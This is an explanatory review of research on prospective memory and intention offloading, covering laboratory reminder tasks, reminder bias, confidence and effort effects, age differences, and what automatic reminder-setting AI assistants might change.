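# Handing intentions to AI assistants: what people gain, what happens when the aid fails, and what becomes of self-monitoring

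## How people remember to act later, and what a reminder takes over

Prospective memory is the ability to remember to carry out an intention at the right time. Psychologists distinguish it from retrospective memory, which holds facts, names and past events. Suppose someone notices at breakfast that a prescription is running out and decides to phone the pharmacy before it closes at six. After hours of unrelated meetings and messages, the person must remember that afternoon to make the call, and must also remember whom to call and why.

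Prospective memory is remembering to do something later. In an ordinary memory test, an experimenter asks people to search their memory. *Dual pathways to prospective remembering* (McDaniel, Umanath and colleagues, 2015) treats the lack of any such request as characteristic of prospective memory. The cue is the time or event at which the action is due, and the ongoing task is whatever the person is doing in the meantime.

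An intention can go wrong as soon as it is formed. In *Thought probes during prospective memory encoding*, Scullin, McDaniel and colleagues (2018) told 680 people across eight experiments to press a key whenever they later saw, for example, the name of a fruit, and immediately asked them what was on their minds. About 43% were mind wandering, though some of them still carried out the intention perfectly well. In the last experiment, people who had thought of particular fruits did better than people who had thought only of the general category. If that carries over to daily life, "ring the pharmacy when the three o'clock meeting ends" is easier to remember than "ring the pharmacy today".

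People can also fail in two ways when the time comes to act. *Everyday memory failures across adulthood* (Niedźwieńska, Sołga and colleagues, 2020) illustrates both with a message for a colleague. If the colleague walks past and the message never comes to mind, prospective memory has failed. If the person remembers that there is a message but not what it was, the failure is retrospective. An alarm with no label helps only with the first kind of failure, because it doesn't show what the person meant to do.

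Gilbert, Boldt and colleagues (2022), in *Outsourcing Memory to External Tools*, estimate that 50 to 70% of everyday memory failures are lapses of prospective memory, or forgetting to do something one intended to do. Their estimate is based on older diary studies. In a diary study by Niedźwieńska and colleagues, 152 adults recorded the memory failures they noticed over a week. Of the 1,319 failures, 838 (64%) were forgotten intentions, including 103 failures to phone, message or visit somebody.

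Reminders mainly help with forgotten plans, which seem to be a minority of the plans people don't carry out. In *Why do we forget* (Haas, Hering and colleagues, 2026), 102 distance-learning students listed 1,823 intentions on the evening before each was due and reported a day later what had become of them. They had not carried out 565, and they put only 54 of those, a little under 10%, down to forgetting. In another research group's data, with 409 plans, the share was about 14%. These findings are compatible with diaries of memory failures, because someone who keeps such a diary does not enter a call they chose to put off. Haas and colleagues relied on people's own explanations, and "I had no time" may be a more comfortable answer than "I forgot". They also collected only non-routine plans, which leaves out things like daily medication.

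### Events and times

An event-based intention is due when something happens, such as meeting a friend, and a time-based intention is due at a certain time or within some interval. The pharmacy call is time-based. It would become event-based if the person planned to stop at the pharmacy when passing it. The students in Haas and colleagues' study listed almost only time-based plans.

In the laboratory, people usually carry out fewer time-based intentions than event-based ones, and the usual explanation is that they have to check a clock but can notice an event without looking for it. Loft, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Poorer event-based compared to time-based prospective memory*, found this pattern and its reverse in the same 79 people. On a standard clinical test, participants solved word puzzles and had to remember, for example, to sign their name when the examiner held up a red pen. They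 carried out 95% of event-based intentions and 78% of time-based ones. In a computerised household, where they added up bills in an office and had jobs to do in other rooms, they carried out 65% of the event-based jobs and 77% of the time-based ones. The events there were things like a washing machine's light changing colour in the bathroom, which participants could see only by going to look. So the difficulty depends less on whether the cue is a time or an event than on whether people have to check for it.

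### The laboratory task

Most of what psychologists know about how intentions come back to mind comes from one experimental design. In *Normal Aging and Prospective Memory*, Einstein and McDaniel (1990) had people do a short-term memory task with words and also press a key whenever a particular target word appeared. They wanted to know whether old age damages this ability and, surprisingly, found no difference between young and old. Later researchers kept the design but changed the tasks. The most common ongoing task is now lexical decision, in which participants press one key if a string of letters is a real word and another if it is not, with an additional key for the target.

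After telling participants to press a special key when a target appears, the experimenter does not mention the key again. A participant who forgets it goes on judging words, and nothing on the screen signals the omission. This is a fair imitation of how people miss something they meant to do at six o'clock. The design lacks the long delay of everyday life, though, since the target often appears within minutes of the instruction.

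### How an intention comes back to mind

According to the psychologist Rebekah Smith, people remember an intention only if they keep some attention in reserve for it. Part of their limited capacity goes to watching for the cue, consciously or not, and is unavailable for anything else. Smith's evidence came from response times in lexical decision, a task in which participants judge whether strings of letters are words. Half of the participants did only this task, while the other half also held an intention to respond to any of six target words. As Valdez and Bugg (2026) describe in *Is Prospective Memory Monitoring Governed by Dual Processes*, participants with the intention answered the ordinary word questions more slowly. This difference, which psychologists call the cost, became the field's standard measure.

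Cost = average response time with an intention − average response time without one

If attention is limited and people slow down on the ongoing task when they also have an intention to remember, watching for the target must use some of that attention. Consistent with this, the participants who slowed down most also did best on the targets.

McDaniel and Einstein accept that people watch for cues but deny that they always need to. In their multiprocess framework, a cue can also bring the intention to mind by itself, which they call spontaneous retrieval. Someone who resolves to press the slash key on seeing the word *rake* stores a link between the two, and reading *rake* properly later may be enough to bring the key press to mind. This works only when the ongoing task directs attention to the features the person had in mind when forming the intention. If the task is to judge whether *rake*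 is a word, the person has to read it as a word, so a specific word is a good cue. The same task doesn't draw attention to first letters, so someone who intends to respond to any word beginning with *r* has to watch for that letter.

To test this, researchers need people who are not watching for the target, which is hard to arrange when participants know they are in a memory experiment. In one experiment that McDaniel and colleagues describe, participants made more than 500 lexical decisions before the target appeared, once. By then, those waiting for a specific word showed no sign of monitoring, and most responded anyway. Those waiting for a non-focal target, one that the ongoing task does not draw attention to, mostly missed it. In another experiment, the researchers told participants that the intention was suspended until a later phase, then presented the target in the current one. Before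 it appeared, none of the 82 participants reported thinking about the intention when the experimenters stopped them to ask. About 40% of those stopped just after it appeared did.

Smith and three colleagues replied in 2007 that holding an intention kept slowing people's answers even with a single, conspicuous target, and concluded that spontaneous retrieval does not happen. In *Prospective Memory and What Costs Do Not Reveal About Retrieval Processes*, Einstein and McDaniel answered that overall slowing does not show how the intention came to mind. That seems right, since a person can watch for the target throughout a block of trials and still have the word itself trigger the response. The slowing may not even measure watching. *A Brief Introduction*, from Washington University in St. Louis, offers another explanation, that people with an intention delay each answer slightly out of caution,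 to give the intention time to surface. This dispute largely doesn't affect the experiments with a suspended intention, which ask people what they were thinking and are better evidence that an intention can return unbidden.

When people do watch for the moment to act, they seldom watch all the time. Valdez and Bugg give the example of having a message for a friend who is often on campus and rarely at the gym. It makes sense to be alert on campus and relax elsewhere. An older model by the psychologist Melissa Guynn splits this alertness into a general readiness, which lasts as long as the person is in the likely place, and a brief check whenever a likely candidate appears. Valdez and Bugg reproduced Guynn's pattern in a close variant of the original task but found little support for it in a lexical decision task, so it is unsettled exactly how people ration their watching.

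Few cues prompt spontaneous retrieval of the pharmacy errand. The afternoon's emails do not draw attention to the shop's closing time, and the clock in the corner of the screen is easy to ignore. Unless the person happens to see the prescription or hears someone mention a chemist, remembering depends on the errand coming to mind from time to time and on the person checking the clock.

### What a reminder does

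Gilbert and colleagues use the term intention offloading for putting a cue outside one's head to trigger a later action. The cue can be a calendar entry or phone alert, but also a note on the door, an empty pill box left beside the kettle, or a colleague who promises to mention it. *Reminders Eliminate Age-Related Declines in Prospective Memory* (Ball, Peper and Robison, 2024) describes an early example from the 1990 study that introduced the laboratory task, in which Einstein and McDaniel let some participants make any memory aid they liked out of pens, paper and rubber bands. Most wrote the instruction down and taped it to the computer screen, and it helped, as reminders generally do.

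A taped note and an alarm help in different ways, though. The note keeps the intention in view, so the person need not hold it in memory, but they still have to notice when the moment to act arrives. An alarm set for half past five turns a time they would have had to watch for into an event that interrupts whatever they are doing.

Whether a reminder also replaces self-monitoring depends on what the word means, because psychologists and designers use it for at least three activities. *Cue monitoring* is keeping attention ready for the moment to act, and Smith took slower answers as evidence of it. *Metacognitive monitoring* is judging how well one's own memory is working or will work, as when the person at breakfast considers the day ahead and doubts they will remember the pharmacy. Ball and colleagues separate this from metacognitive control, which means acting on the judgement, for instance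 by setting an alarm. The third activity is *noticing a missed goal*, such as realising at twenty past six that they never made the call.

People can take a while to realise that they have forgotten something. In the diary study *I forgot that I forgot* (2023), participants recorded when each lapse occurred and when they realised it. Niedźwieńska and colleagues warned their own diarists to expect a delay, giving the example of opening the fridge in the evening and finding that they had forgotten to buy milk. Someone who forgets to phone for more tablets may not find out until the tablets run out. Diaries of memory failures cannot include lapses that nobody ever notices, so they must undercount by some unknown amount.

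### Three kinds of aid

A reminder that the user sets takes over only cue monitoring. Someone who dictates a reminder to a digital assistant such as Amazon's Alexa still has to decide that a phone call needs one. If they set it for half past five, the alarm rings then even if they made the call at noon. If they silence it, intending to call after one more email, they again have to remember without help, over a shorter delay but with the same risk of forgetting.

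An assistant can also set a reminder from what it has heard or read. For example, a user might message their sister that the pharmacy shuts at six and they must ring today, and software with access to the messages schedules an alert. As before, the software takes over cue monitoring. It also takes over much of the metacognitive work, because the user never had to judge whether they would remember on their own. They may instead need to ask whether the assistant picked up the remark and got the time right. If the user dismisses the alert, they still have to notice that they haven't made the call.

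A watching assistant compares what a user is doing with what they meant to do and alerts them when the two differ. With access to the call log, it could detect at ten to six that the user hasn't called the pharmacy. It thus takes over noticing a missed goal, which neither kind of reminder does. Because the pharmacy is still open, the warning also takes over cue monitoring, and a user who trusts it has little reason to judge their own memory. But the assistant can't tell from a call log whether the user forgot the call or decided to leave it until tomorrow. In Haas and colleagues' study, students had changed their priorities or rescheduled in 190 cases, more than three times as often as they had forgotten.

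## Deciding which intentions to hand over

Setting a reminder takes a little time and effort, and Gilbert and colleagues point out that the cost would become unacceptable if people did it for everything they mean to do, including going to work, eating and sleeping. So people have to choose. A reminder is worth setting when it adds more than it costs:

(chance of acting with it − chance of acting without it) × value of acting > cost of the reminder

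Suppose the person who needs to phone the pharmacy would remember 60% of the time unaided and would make the call 95% of the time with an alarm. If missing the call means a two-hour trip to an emergency clinic, the alarm saves 0.35 × 120 = 42 minutes on average and takes perhaps fifteen seconds to set. These numbers are invented, but it is hard to find plausible ones that change the conclusion. An alarm for lunch isn't worth setting because hunger is reminder enough. An alarm also adds little when the person will probably put the call off even if reminded, as Haas and colleagues' students often did with their plans.

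Even a small risk of forgetting can justify a reminder if enough depends on remembering. Someone who is 98% sure to remember to collect a child from school may well want an alarm. People seem to take value into account. In *Value-based routing of delayed intentions into brain-based versus external memory stores*, Dupont, Zhu and Gilbert found that participants preferred to hand over their high-value intentions.

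Psychologists have turned the rule into an experiment in which people earn fewer points per item when they use reminders. In an example from Gilbert and colleagues, a person earns 10 points for every item they remember unaided and remembers 55% of them, so they can expect 5.5 points an item. With reminders they remember everything, so they should use reminders if they earn 6 points an item that way and rely on memory if they earn 5. In terms of the rule, the reminder raises the chance of acting by 45 percentage points, which is worth 4.5 points. That is more than the 4 points they give up by accepting 6 instead of 10, but less than the 5 they give up by accepting 5.

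The rule leaves out the burden of keeping an intention in mind. In *Cognitive offloading is value-based decision making* (2024), Gilbert models memory as a limited space, so that holding one intention leaves less room for others. Setting a reminder takes a small physical action, but people can store practically any number of them. Simulations based on these two assumptions reproduce much of what people do in experiments, including handing over more intentions when they have more to remember. Someone already keeping several things in mind therefore has a somewhat stronger reason to set a reminder than the rule suggests.

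### Two tasks with numbered circles

Laboratory tasks used to give people little or no chance to set their own reminders. Gilbert (2014), in *Strategic offloading of delayed intentions into the external environment*, designed a task that lets them. Participants see ten yellow circles, numbered 1 to 10, at random positions in a box on the screen and drag them to the bottom edge in order. Before they start, they learn that one or three of the circles have to go somewhere else, for example that number 3 goes to the top. They can try to remember this, or they can drag circle 3 near the top edge straight away, so that its position reminds them what to do when they get to it, much as a parcel left by the front door reminds someone to take it.

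Half of the 100 participants also had to answer an arithmetic question partway through each trial. People set more reminders for three circles than for one, and more when the arithmetic interrupted them. Gilbert then locked the circles in place for another 100 people, so that they had to rely on memory, and the interruptions made them miss more circles. The interruptions had not lowered accuracy among people who could set reminders, which suggests that they expected to forget more when interrupted and set reminders to prevent it. Most people, though, set a reminder for nearly every special circle or for almost none.

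In *Strategic reminder setting for time-based intentions*, when participants had longer to wait before acting, they also set more reminders and benefited more from them. But the longest wait was only about 30 seconds, and people in Gilbert's basic task held their intentions for around 10 seconds.

The circle task is very different from remembering at breakfast to phone somebody in the afternoon, so Gilbert checked whether it was related to everyday remembering. Participants could earn 25 cents a day by visiting a web page on three named days over the following week. All 996 people in the analysis had said they meant to collect all three payments, but 47% collected none. Accuracy on the circle task predicted how many payments people collected better than the standard prospective memory tasks did, but the correlation was only 0.13. Some people may have lost the link or decided that 25 cents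 wasn't worth the trouble. The circle task is more useful for studying how people choose between memory and reminders than for estimating how often they will forget real errands.

Gilbert's task shows how often people set reminders but not whether they set too many. Gilbert, Bird and colleagues (2020), in *Optimal Use of Reminders*, therefore made participants give up points to use them. Engeler and Gilbert (2020), in *The effect of metacognitive training on confidence and strategic reminder setting*, used the same design. Each trial has 25 circles, ten of them special, with six on the screen at any time. A special circle first appears in blue, orange or pink, then fades to yellow after two seconds. When its turn comes, the participant must drag it to the side of the box that matches its original colour. Several special circles are usually waiting at once, so hardly anyone remembers them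 all.

On some trials participants have to rely on memory, and on others they have to set reminders, which gives the experimenters each person's accuracy with both methods. On nine more trials they choose between 10 points for each correct circle from memory and a smaller number, from 1 to 9, with reminders. The experimenters work out the offer at which the two methods would earn that person the same:

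Optimal indifference point = 10 × accuracy from memory ÷ accuracy with reminders

They then fit a curve to the person's choices to find the offer at which he or she was actually equally likely to choose either method. The difference is the reminder bias:

Reminder bias = optimal indifference point − actual indifference point

A positive bias means the person accepted reminders at point values where memory would have earned more. Engeler and Gilbert's control group got 50% of the special circles right from memory and 96% with reminders, so they should have switched to reminders at about 5.2 points. Their average bias was 1.16, so they actually switched at about 4.

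### How large the bias is

Gilbert, Bird and colleagues found that participants were biased towards reminders even when they earned money for choosing well, and that individual differences in the bias were stable over time. The largest test so far is probably *Transdiagnostic compulsivity is associated with reduced reminder setting* (Boldt, Fox and colleagues, 2025), with 600 people online. Participants got 59% right from memory and 96% with reminders, and their average bias was 0.52 points.

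That mistake loses people few points. With those accuracies, relying on memory earns about 5.9 points a circle. Someone who wrongly takes reminders at an offer half a point too low gives up about half a point, less than a tenth of their earnings, and loses nothing on offers well above or below that. The average also hides a lot of variation. Boldt and colleagues' figures imply a standard deviation of about 2.5 points, five times the average, so many participants must have taken too few reminders. Some of this spread will be noise, because each person's estimate rests on only a few choices.

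It is also debatable whether all of this is a mistake. The optimal choice in this task is the one that earns the most points, however unpleasant the trial is. Someone who dislikes trying to keep track of ten coloured circles, and gives up half a point per circle to avoid it, may be choosing sensibly.

A bias towards reminders in the laboratory also doesn't mean that people set too many in daily life. Experimenters have to attach a penalty to reminders, or everyone would choose them every time. Setting a phone alarm doesn't take away 40% of an errand's value. When reminders take so little effort, the rule favours setting one for almost anything a person might plausibly forget and would mind forgetting, and many people may set far fewer than that.

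### What pushes people towards reminders

People have to guess how often they would forget without a reminder, and participants in these experiments mostly guess too pessimistically. Engeler and Gilbert's control group underestimated their unaided accuracy by about 15 percentage points, while Boldt and colleagues' 600 participants underestimated theirs by a little under 4. One exception is *Microstructural organization of superior longitudinal fasciculus and cingulum bundle*, in which participants got 60% right from memory and their predictions matched their performance.

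These beliefs affect people's choices even when the beliefs are wrong. In 2015 Gilbert had people do the circle task first from memory and then with the option of reminders, and asked them during both phases how well they thought they would do. Gilbert and colleagues report in their review that people who had done badly in the first phase set more reminders in the second, and so did people who merely expected to do badly. In one experiment, confidence was unrelated to accuracy (the correlation was −0.01) but still predicted who would set reminders.

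The experimenter in that study told participants about the reminder strategy. In everyday life people often have to think of one for themselves, and perhaps only able and well-organised people do. Boldt and Gilbert (2019), in *Confidence guides spontaneous cognitive offloading*, tested this with 363 people, about half of whom were given no hint that they could use the circles as reminders. Everyone practised "charging" the circles by dragging them over a picture of a battery, so that moving them wouldn't feel like cheating. People who had been told about the strategy used it for 53% of the special circles, and those who had to invent it used it for 39%. In both groups, people with less confidence in their memory set more reminders, regardless of how accurate their memory was. Among those told about the strategy at the start, accuracy made no detectable difference to how many reminders they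 set.

Such a correlation could arise because a third trait, such as caution, makes people both doubt themselves and set reminders. The best evidence against this is an experiment in which Gilbert, Bird and colleagues altered people's confidence directly. They gave participants either easy or hard practice trials. Independently, they gave some participants encouraging comments on their performance and told others there was "room for improvement", though the comments described the same results. Easy practice and praise both raised confidence without changing accuracy, and people who became more confident used fewer reminders.

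Ngai and Gilbert (2026), in *Metacognitive training facilitates optimal cognitive offloading*, cite a contrary result from Grinschgl and colleagues, who told people, falsely, that their working memory was above or below average. This changed participants' confidence but not how much they relied on the screen when copying a pattern. Copying a pattern does not involve remembering to do something later, so the result may have little bearing on reminders. Ngai and Gilbert also cite work by Scott and Gilbert in which people's confidence predicted how they used reminders for their own plans in daily life.

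Low confidence can't fully explain why people use too many reminders. Participants in the 2020 experiment who had both easy practice and praise became overconfident. If confidence alone drove the bias, they should have used too few reminders, but they still used too many, though the bias was smaller. Engeler and Gilbert trained people until they were no longer underconfident, and the bias remained. However, Ngai and Gilbert did get better choices from similar training when they added a bonus for high scores.

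Part of the remaining bias seems to come from a wish to avoid mental effort. Sachdeva and Gilbert reasoned that if people over-use reminders only because they misjudge their memory, paying them by results should make no difference, since they are already choosing what they think will score best. Payment should matter if they are avoiding the effort of remembering. Gilbert and colleagues report that payment reduced the bias but did not remove it. This is reasonable evidence for effort avoidance but not conclusive, because people who stand to earn money may also think harder about which offer to take. When Gilbert, Bird and colleagues told participants which method was likely to earn them more, the bias disappeared. So people will make the effort when they know that avoiding it is likely to lose them money.

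Engeler and Gilbert suggest some other possible reasons. People may prefer a steady score to a higher but less predictable one, or may not want to look stupid by making errors. Some may be bad at the arithmetic, though it isn't clear why that would lead them to use too many reminders instead of too few. Nobody has worked out how much each reason contributes.

Habit also affects the choice. In the second experiment of a study by Scarampi and Gilbert, described in the 2022 review, one group had to use reminders in the first phase of the circle task and another had to rely on memory. When both groups could then choose freely, people tended to keep doing what they had been doing. This may help explain why so many participants in the original task set reminders either all the time or never. It also means that the fact that someone manages their intentions in a certain way is weak evidence that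 it suits them.

### Older adults and children

Psychologists expected older people to rely on reminders more than young people do. Older adults tend to do worse than young adults on prospective memory in the laboratory but as well or better in daily life. One explanation was that they use diaries and notes more at home. They also often say their memory is poor, and Gilbert had found that older participants set more reminders in the original online experiments.

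Gilbert and colleagues summarise two later studies with less clear-cut results. In one, Scarampi and Gilbert compared people aged 18 to 30 with people aged 65 to 84 on the circle task. The older group remembered less when they could not set reminders, especially with three circles to remember. When reminders were available, they set only slightly more than the younger group, a difference that could easily have been chance, and they still did worse. They had overestimated how well they would do unaided, whereas the younger group's estimates were about right.

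Tsai and colleagues then used the task with prices. Their older participants again had poorer memories, and this time they clearly chose reminders more often than the young. But they also needed them more often, and relative to that need, on average, they showed no significant bias in either direction. Unlike the older group, the young were underconfident, and they chose too many reminders.

Both studies found that older people use more reminders because they need them more, not because they like them more. Their findings differ on whether older people judge their own memories correctly. This matters because an older person who is overconfident may not set an alarm to take their tablets. Both studies compared different people of different ages, so they can't show how a person's use of reminders changes as they grow older.

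Children under about nine have a different difficulty. Redshaw and colleagues gave children between about 7 and 13 the circle task on a tablet, with one or three circles to remember, and asked them how well they expected to do. From about age eleven, children set many more reminders when there were three circles, as adults do. The youngest set them equally often in both cases, even though they knew three circles were harder and were, if anything, more aware of it than the older children. In the terms introduced earlier, their metacognitive monitoring was sound but their metacognitive control was not.

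Whether young children use reminders selectively depends on the task. Bulley and colleagues found that children as young as four did so on a simpler memory test once someone had shown them how, although only older children thought of the method on their own. The circle task may be harder for young children because they have to remember something for later and because easy and hard trials come in random order.

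Boldt and colleagues tested whether people prone to compulsive behaviour and intrusive thoughts also use reminders differently. They scored 600 participants on these traits from their answers to questions about symptoms of several mental health conditions. People with high scores were more confident in their memory than others and less inclined to use reminders. Overconfidence explained only part of the difference in reminder use. The researchers had predicted that high scorers would set more reminders, in the way that some people with obsessive-compulsive disorder repeatedly check a lock. The effects were small, and the participants came from the general population, so the result is weak evidence about patients with a diagnosis.

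### When setting a reminder takes no effort

In the studies described so far, using a reminder meant giving up points. Chiu and Gilbert (2023), in *Influence of the physical effort of reminder-setting on strategic offloading*, instead varied the physical effort of setting one. They gave 52 people a version of the circle task with two, four or six special circles per trial. On some trials, participants could set a reminder just by dragging the circle, as before. On others, each reminder opened a window that they had to click and close five times before continuing. Chiu and Gilbert compare this to a badly designed phone app that takes too many taps.

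Because each reminder took five clicks, setting one for every special circle took 30 clicks in a trial with six and 10 in a trial with two, so the trials with the most to remember were also the most tiresome. A second experiment, with another 52 people, required 15 clicks for the first reminder in each trial and none for the rest. The table shows the share of special circles for which participants set reminders.

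| Special circles in the trial | Experiment 1, no clicks | Experiment 1, 5 clicks per reminder | Experiment 2, no clicks | Experiment 2, 15 clicks once per trial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 41% | 12% | 48% | 27% |
| 4 | 69% | 19% | 78% | 45% |
| 6 | 84% | 38% | 91% | 68% |

At every level of difficulty, people set fewer reminders when setting them took extra clicks. The clicking took only a few seconds, but it led people to give up reminders that would have helped them. With six circles to remember, they missed more circles when reminders took more work.

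Chiu and Gilbert had expected the clicks to matter least with six circles, when people most needed help. In the second experiment, the drop was largest with four circles and smaller with two or six. They suggest that people are most sensitive to effort when they are unsure whether a reminder is worthwhile, and Gilbert's later model produces the same pattern. By the rule at the start of this section, a little more or less effort won't change the decision when a reminder is clearly worth having or clearly not, but it can when the benefit and the effort are nearly balanced. The evidence for the pattern is fairly thin, because the researchers had not planned this analysis and the statistical result was borderline.

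In the first experiment's trials with two circles, participants remembered 96% of the circles without help, and reminders did not make them noticeably more accurate. Yet they set reminders for 41% of the circles. When reminders are easy to set, people apparently use them even for things they would have remembered anyway.

With an assistant that reads a message about the pharmacy and schedules an alert, the user doesn't have to do even the equivalent of dragging a circle. Chiu and Gilbert did not test anything like this, since their participants still had to notice each circle and decide to move it. What follows is inference from their results and the rule.

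If people set more reminders when doing so is easier, automatic capture should greatly increase the number of intentions that have reminders. Most of the benefit should come from intentions that people would otherwise have left to memory, because a reminder barely seemed worth the trouble or because they were busy at the time. Automatic capture would probably be most helpful to people who overestimate their memory, such as the older participants in Scarampi and Gilbert's study, because they would not have to decide that they needed help. Underconfident young adults would gain less because they would already have set reminders for many of their intentions.

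Even when an assistant captures intentions automatically, the user still has to read each alert, stop what they are doing and decide whether it matters. Suppose an assistant picks up twenty intentions a day and the user would have forgotten three. The other seventeen alerts interrupt the user with no benefit, and some will concern plans the user has since changed. When people set their own reminders, the small effort makes them choose beforehand which intentions need one, although they don't choose very well. With automatic capture, either the software has to make that choice or the user has to make it when the alert arrives.

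Software can't easily judge whether a particular person would have remembered an errand unaided. But it can detect several of the conditions that made people forget, or set reminders, in these experiments: a long delay, several other pending intentions, and a day full of interruptions. It can also often tell whether anything in the user's afternoon is likely to bring the errand to mind. It can't easily infer how much the user would mind missing the errand, so it should ask when the answer isn't obvious.

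The user also does not have to set an alarm for every captured intention. An entry in a list is easy to ignore, so an assistant can reasonably put everything it hears there and keep alarms for calls like the one to the pharmacy, which the user cannot make after six. The list has the same drawback as the note taped to the screen in the 1990 experiment, and a list in a closed app is worse because the user has to remember to open it.

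## Measuring how much a reminder helps

The rule for deciding what to hand over depends on how much a reminder changes the chance that someone acts. In daily life, people see only what happens with the reminder or what happens without it. Someone who sets an alarm and then phones the pharmacy can't tell whether they would have phoned anyway. Comparing people who set reminders with people who don't doesn't help much, because people with poor memories tend to set more of them. Reminder users might carry out no more of their intentions than everyone else even if every reminder helped.

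Experimenters avoid this problem by deciding who has a reminder. They test the same people with and without one, or divide people into groups at random. The test also has to be hard enough to leave room for improvement. With only two circles to remember, Chiu and Gilbert's participants did so well unaided that reminders could hardly improve their scores. But if the test is so hard that nearly everyone scores zero, the experimenter can't tell people who forgot from people who gave up. Participants also need a demanding ongoing task, or they will repeat the intention to themselves until it is due.

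It also matters when participants hear about the reminder. People learn an intention less thoroughly if they expect a reminder, so promising one beforehand affects their memory as well as giving them an aid. In their comparison of older and younger adults, Ball and colleagues let participants learn what to look out for before telling them whether they would have reminders.

### The size of the benefit

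Gilbert and colleagues report that in the 2020 experiments where participants gave up points to use reminders, they forgot about 45% of the special circles when they relied on memory and about 5% with reminders. Ball, Peper and colleagues (2021), in *Individual differences in working memory capacity predict benefits to memory*, found much the same with 268 students, who did three versions of the task with numbers or letters on the circles. In each version, the students got about 57% right unaided and between 92% and 97% with reminders.

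These figures describe reminders that people use properly. Ball, Peper and colleagues excluded ten students who averaged below 70% with reminders, judging that they had probably not followed the instructions. Ten people out of 279 can't have changed the averages much, but outside the laboratory, silencing an alarm and then forgetting the task is a common way for a reminder to fail. A circle placed by the left edge of the box also shows both which circle needs special treatment and what to do with it, while many everyday reminders show only one of these.

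Peper, Alakbarova and Ball (2023), in *Benefits From Prospective Memory Offloading Depend on Memory Load and Reminder Type*, used a task closer to the standard laboratory design. Students judged whether each of 200 words had two or three syllables. They also had to press the 7 key whenever a word they had learned beforehand came up, about once in every 25 words. Some students had learned one word and others four, and about half of the students could see their learned words in yellow at the top of the screen throughout.

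In a second experiment, the students learned categories, such as birds, and had to respond to any example, such as *parakeet*. In a third, each target had its own response, such as typing *negative* on seeing *positive*. Some pairs were closely related, like that one, and others were unrelated, like *renounce* and *sculpture*. The table shows the share of targets to which students responded correctly.

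| What students had to respond to | Without reminder | With reminder | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| One word | 86% | 97% | 11 |
| Four words | 55% | 83% | 28 |
| One category | 51% | 58% | 7 |
| Four categories | 11% | 47% | 36 |
| Words with a related response | 59% | 80% | 21 |
| Words with an unrelated response | 27% | 69% | 42 |

In each experiment the reminder added more points when there was more to remember. But it prevented a smaller share of the misses, about three fifths with four words compared with about four fifths with one. The gain in points is more useful for deciding whether to set a reminder, because the rule multiplies that gain by the value of acting.

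Peper and colleagues had first tried comparing four words with eight, and then five with ten. Reminders helped in those experiments, but no more with the longer list than with the shorter one. The researchers decided that four words were already a heavy load, which seems fair, and redesigned the comparison. Reminders then helped more under the heavier load in all three experiments. The evidence therefore suggests that reminders help more with several intentions than with one, but not that the benefit keeps growing as the list gets longer. This is compatible with Chiu and Gilbert's finding that, when reminders were easy to set in the circle task, accuracy did not fall significantly between two circles and six.

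The gain of 7 points for a single category could easily have been chance. A student looking out for birds is unlikely to forget that the category is birds. The difficulty is noticing that *parakeet* counts while working out how many syllables it has, and the word "birds" at the top of the screen doesn't point that out. With four categories, the list saves students from keeping all four in mind and lets them check a doubtful word, but even then they missed more than half. As with the note taped to the screen, students still have to watch for the cues themselves.

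Peper and colleagues found that reminders did not make students significantly slower or less accurate at judging syllables, and concluded that reminders helped without impairing that task. The evidence for this is weaker than it sounds, because students with four words or four categories on display took about 0.2 seconds longer per word than students without the list. With 35 to 50 people in each group, a real delay of that size could easily fail to reach statistical significance.

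A newer experiment with 320 students found an even larger gain. Dupre and Ball (2026), in *Let it go*, gave them a lexical decision task in which they had to press the space bar whenever they saw one of four particular words, then type the word paired with it. In the second half of the experiment, students who had the pairs on the screen got about 75% right, while a comparable group without them got 24%. The gain was as large as 50 points or so because unaided performance was so poor.

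### Older adults and people with less working memory

Older people seem to have the most trouble with intentions that require them to watch for a cue, and less with those that a specific cue brings to mind without watching. If so, a reminder that makes watching easier should help them more than it helps younger people. Ball and colleagues tested this with the syllable task, using an eye tracker to record how often people looked at the top of the screen, where the reminders appeared. Everyone did four rounds, with one or four targets, each with and without reminders. In the rounds without reminders, the experimenters put unrelated words at the top so that the display looked the same.

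When the targets were specific words, 39 older adults did as well as 57 younger adults, both with and without reminders. When the targets were categories, the 37 older participants did worse than the 44 younger ones only in the round with four categories and no reminders. When reminders were available for four categories, the older participants looked at them more often than the younger ones did, which probably explains how they caught up.

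The title *Reminders Eliminate Age-Related Declines in Prospective Memory* is somewhat stronger than the data support. Older people gained more from reminders overall (p = 0.020), but the test of whether this extra gain depended on having four categories was not statistically significant (p = 0.097), and each round had only four targets. The older volunteers, aged 67 on average, had nearly 16 years of education, so they may have been in better shape than most people their age.

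Ball and colleagues also describe two earlier studies in which reminders helped both age groups equally, so the gap between them remained. One was Scarampi and Gilbert's experiment with circles. In the other, from 2012, Henry and colleagues had people play a computerised board game that simulated a week of errands. The gap remained even in a version of the game where the to-do list appeared automatically, so it probably wasn't caused by older players failing to use the list. Reminders clearly help older adults, but it is unsettled whether they help them more than younger adults.

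Ball, Peper and colleagues asked a similar question about working memory, the ability to hold information in mind while doing something else. They measured it with three tests, including one that required students to remember letters while solving sums. Students with more working memory remembered more of the circles unaided. With reminders, working memory made no detectable difference. The researchers point out that nearly everyone scored close to 100% with reminders, so with such little variation in scores they could have missed a weak relationship.

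Whether a small gap remains matters less to users than to theorists, because it makes little practical difference if people with poor working memory also get nearly everything right. It could matter with reminders that are harder to use than a circle by the edge of a box, such as a long list that people have to search.

### What a reminder should contain

An intention has two parts, the cue and the action, and a reminder can name either or both. In their fourth experiment, Peper and colleagues gave 171 students four pairs of unrelated words, such as *candle* and *elbow*, and told them to type the second word when they saw the first. Some students saw the whole pairs at the top of the screen, some saw only the cue words, some saw only the action words, and some had no reminder.

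Students with no reminder got 30% right, and those who saw both the cue words and the action words got 67%. Those who saw only the cue words got 24%, no better than having no reminder. Those who saw only the action words got 46%, a gain that just missed the significance threshold, which the researchers had made stricter because they were making several comparisons. They had expected the cue words to help more than the action words.

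Cue words alone were enough in the first two experiments, where the action was always to press the same key. So naming the cue may be enough when the action is obvious, but a reminder for several intentions with different actions should name both the cue and the action. Students didn't seem to realise this, as they reported checking all three kinds of reminder about equally often, even though only one clearly helped.

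Earlier experiments are less consistent. In 1998 Guynn, McDaniel and Einstein showed people brief reminders about a minute before the target. Naming the cue and the action together helped, but naming the cue alone did not. Peper and colleagues' two summaries of that study differ on whether naming the action alone helped. Gilbert and colleagues' review cites evidence from Ryder and colleagues that naming the cue can be more effective than naming the action. The most likely explanation is that it helps to name whichever part the person would otherwise forget, and that this part varies with the task.

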